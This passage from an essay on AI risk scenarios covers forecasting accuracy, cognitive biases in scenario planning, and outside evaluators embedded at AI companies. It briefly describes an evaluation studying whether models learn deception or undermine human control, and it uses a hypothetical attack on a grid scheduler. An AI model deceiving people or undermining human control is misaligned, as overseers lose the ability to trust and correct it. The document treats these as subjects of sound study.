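Even for deliberate harm, a list of 19 broad uses was bound to include some that came true. The list was more accurate about what AI would make possible than about how much harm people would do with it, or when. The extortion case and the surge in software flaws both came after the five-year period had ended.

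### Forecasts that somebody can score

Forecasts with numbers and dates allow a stricter test. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of them with events:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
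| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on employment and economic output | None yet (most forecasters) | None yet |

Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting political events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that when they said six months, a good guess was six to 18 months.

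Todd chose which forecasts to score, and several of the rows reflect the same surprise about reasoning ability. Epoch AI, a research group, got a milder result when it checked a survey of predictions for 2025. The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and fairly close on most other tests, but forecasts for Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that SaferAI used in its risk models, were 20 percentage points too low.

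That exception makes scenarios about attackers less trustworthy. The case of the gang that wants to keep the scheduler running depended entirely on an estimated one-in-50 chance of rewriting the control software. Such estimates go out of date whenever hacking ability grows faster than expected. The company's decline depends much less on ability and more on budgets, training courses and habit, which change slowly. Todd's last row supports this, since people correctly expected the economy to change less than the test scores.

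Asking experts for a range helps less than one might hope. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked people questions about AI in 2027 and had them give ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answers. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no outcome could fall within more than half of them.

### How a good story misleads

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations that year. The average estimates were 0.14% for the break and 0.47%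 for the invasion and break together. An invasion and a break together cannot be more likely than a break, because a break occurs whenever both do.

Each step that a writer adds to a scenario makes it more convincing and less probable. If a story has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a chance of

0.8⁸ ≈ 17%

Motives seem especially persuasive. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people judged it more likely that a suspect had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police than that he had simply killed an employee. Deliberate scenarios nearly always include a motive. The energy ministry's scheme is easier to believe because the ministry had lost two court cases, although a ministry could do the same thing without ever going to court. The company's decline has almost no plot, so readers will probably underestimate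 its likelihood by comparison.

Tversky and Kahneman also tested a remedy. They asked about a survey of men's health, and 65% of people gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When the question was how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made this mistake. An expert panel could do the same by imagining 100 countries with a scheduler like this one. It would first estimate how many would lose the power to shut the scheduler down for any reason, and then how many would lose it through a ministry's plot.

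Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades collecting experts' political predictions, described a related problem with scenario exercises in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). When experts worked through detailed stories about the possible futures of countries such as Canada, they gave each story's ending a higher probability, until their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. The effect was strongest among open-minded experts, who had otherwise been the better forecasters.

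For the grid, suppose that a group starts out 90% sure of a normal winter. It then spends a day on scenarios and ends up with these figures (all invented):

| Outcome | After the exercise | Scaled to add up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal winter | 80% | 64% |
| A gang takes over the scheduler | 15% | 12% |
| The ministry rations a province | 12% | 9.6% |
| A faulty update causes a blackout | 10% | 8% |
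| A storm causes a blackout | 8% | 6.4% |

Scaling the figures fixes the arithmetic but makes the forecast more alarming, because the group told no story about a normal winter. The group would do better to settle the total for all disasters first, at 10%, and then divide it into 6% for the deliberate route and 4% for the accidental one. Even that split depends on which stories the group happened to tell and how well it told them.

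Training seems to help, at least with ordinary questions. Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned people in a large forecasting tournament to different kinds of training. People who learned to build scenarios carefully did better than those with no training, and people who learned to reason with probabilities, for example by starting from how often similar events had happened, did best. Over four years, about an hour of training made forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate. The questions mostly concerned political events within the next year, so the result is weak evidence about disasters that have never happened.

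AI forecasters may soon provide a further check. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions. But a scenario consists almost entirely of conditional questions, such as how likely a blackout is if the engineers have stopped training, and we don't yet know whether AI forecasters do as well on those.

The third bias affects how large people judge a harm to be, rather than how probable. In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske had people read about the head of a company whose investment cost employees part of their pay. In one version he had made a mistake, and in the other he had meant them to lose the money to make them work harder. The employees lost the same amount in both versions, yet readers judged the intended harm to be worse. In another study, people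 saw a list of costs from a disaster and estimated the total. Those who thought someone had caused it on purpose guessed too high, while the others came close. The bias persisted when Ames and Fiske paid people for accuracy, and it appeared to come from a wish to assign blame.

Such a bias could easily change the regulator's ranking of safeguards. Staff vetting saved 4.0 units a year, assuming a gang's attack does 500 units of harm, while reliability testing saved 3.2. If the panel had inflated the harm figure by half, the real harm would be about 333 units, and vetting would save only 2.7 units a year, less than testing. Since payment did not remove the bias, a better precaution might be to have the damage estimated by engineers who know only how many households lose power and for how long.

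All three biases tend to favour scenarios of deliberate harm. Forecasters tend to underestimate hacking ability, which has the opposite effect. Nobody has measured how far these errors cancel out.

### Companies as authors

Commercial interests can also bias the scenarios a company writes about its own models. The company has reason to avoid scenarios that would delay a release, and perhaps to prefer ones in which a criminal is at fault and the remedy is a feature it can build. A frightening scenario can advertise how powerful a model is. Outside authors have interests too. For example, VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, and research groups raise money by finding risks. The two groups sometimes overlap. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, two of the 2018 report's 26 authors, later co-founded Anthropic.

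One way to check a company's account is to give outsiders access to the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions.

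The limits became clear three weeks later with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That question matters for any scenario in which people lose track of what AI is doing. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's post, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the removals, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly how much is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning.

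OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it fell short of the promise, but welcomed the choice of partners and that OpenAI had acted voluntarily.

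The projects are also narrow, because neither covers ordinary mistakes or a developer's executives misusing a model. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people working inside the company for four months. They will ask whether training rewards a model for undermining human control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Those four questions amount to a misalignment scenario written by outsiders, which is a real improvement on leaving the job to the company.

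Apollo Research also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This matters because a report of "no problem found" is much weaker evidence if the evaluator could not look where problems were most likely. For example, if an inspector at the grid company reports no problems, the public needs to know whether the company let the inspector see the night shift.

### When a scenario is a usable plan

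A thorough account of a deliberate attack, with each action matched to somebody who can carry it out, is also a set of instructions. Recent attacks on software flaws show how fast attackers can use them. Cornelißen cites a CrowdStrike finding that 88% of attacks for which working sample code had been published began within 48 hours of publication. In February 2026 US officials warned of attacks on a flaw in BeyondTrust's software that an AI agent had found. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of its disclosure, and five more within a week, according to Greig.

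Brundage and colleagues recommended that researchers in sensitive technical areas assess the risks before they publish. Their own stories were fairly safe because they described what WannaLaugh did without including working code. Since October 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have discussed minor and moderate flaws in public, where more people can help fix them, and have accepted only reports of serious flaws in private. A scenario writer could similarly publish the broken principle, the barrier that failed and the remedy, but give the exact method only to those who have to fix the flaw.

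When authors keep part of a scenario private, fewer people can find mistakes in that part. Scenarios of accidental harm rarely help anyone do harm, so authors can usually publish them in full for critics to examine. The most dangerous scenarios of deliberate harm get the least criticism, which is a reason to trust their details less.

### Planning without scenarios

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put much less weight on scenarios of catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of speculative AI disasters, and that measures designed to prevent one may make others worse. Restricting advanced AI to a few companies, for example, might keep it from terrorists but would also concentrate power and create single points of failure. They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly enough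 for institutions to adapt. They would therefore make resilience the main policy, preparing society to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. Much of the defence would be outside the AI model, for instance in filters that catch fraudulent emails, whether a person or a machine wrote them.

American policy on software flaws already works partly in this way. Under a directive of June 2026, which Cornelißen describes, federal agencies decide how urgently to fix a flaw by asking four questions: whether outsiders can reach the system over the internet, whether anyone is known to be exploiting the flaw, whether an attack could run automatically, and how much control it would give the attacker. In the worst case, they have three days to fix the flaw. Agencies can answer these questions without imagining who the attacker is or what they want. Regular manual operation of the grid has the same advantage,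 because it helps no matter what has disabled the scheduler.

But a regulator has to know what to be resilient against. By working out how a shutdown could fail, the regulator learned that the grid depends on six engineers and a separate demand forecast. With only a general policy of being prepared, it might have bought more diesel for the hospitals and never changed the training course. Some losses also leave nothing to recover with, as Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of an existential outcome implies, so preparing to limit the damage afterwards would not help.

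Todd's results provide another reply. In late 2024, the typical AI researcher thought that AI was about 30 years away from solving a famous mathematical problem. A government that prepared only for what most experts then found realistic would have been badly late. *AI 2027*, a detailed story about superhuman AI arriving within a few years, was among the most speculative policy writing, yet Todd reports that events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace. The story may still be wrong about what happens next, and Tversky and Kahneman's results are a good reason to doubt any plot that long. Narayanan and Kapoor can also point out that they predicted slow effects on the economy, that the effects have been slow so far, and that test scores were never their main concern.

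The two sides are closer on policy than on forecasts. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote later in 2025 with several members of the *AI 2027* team, argues that transparency and outside audits are worth having whichever side is right. It also says that AI should not yet control critical systems, which would rule out the grid's scheduler.
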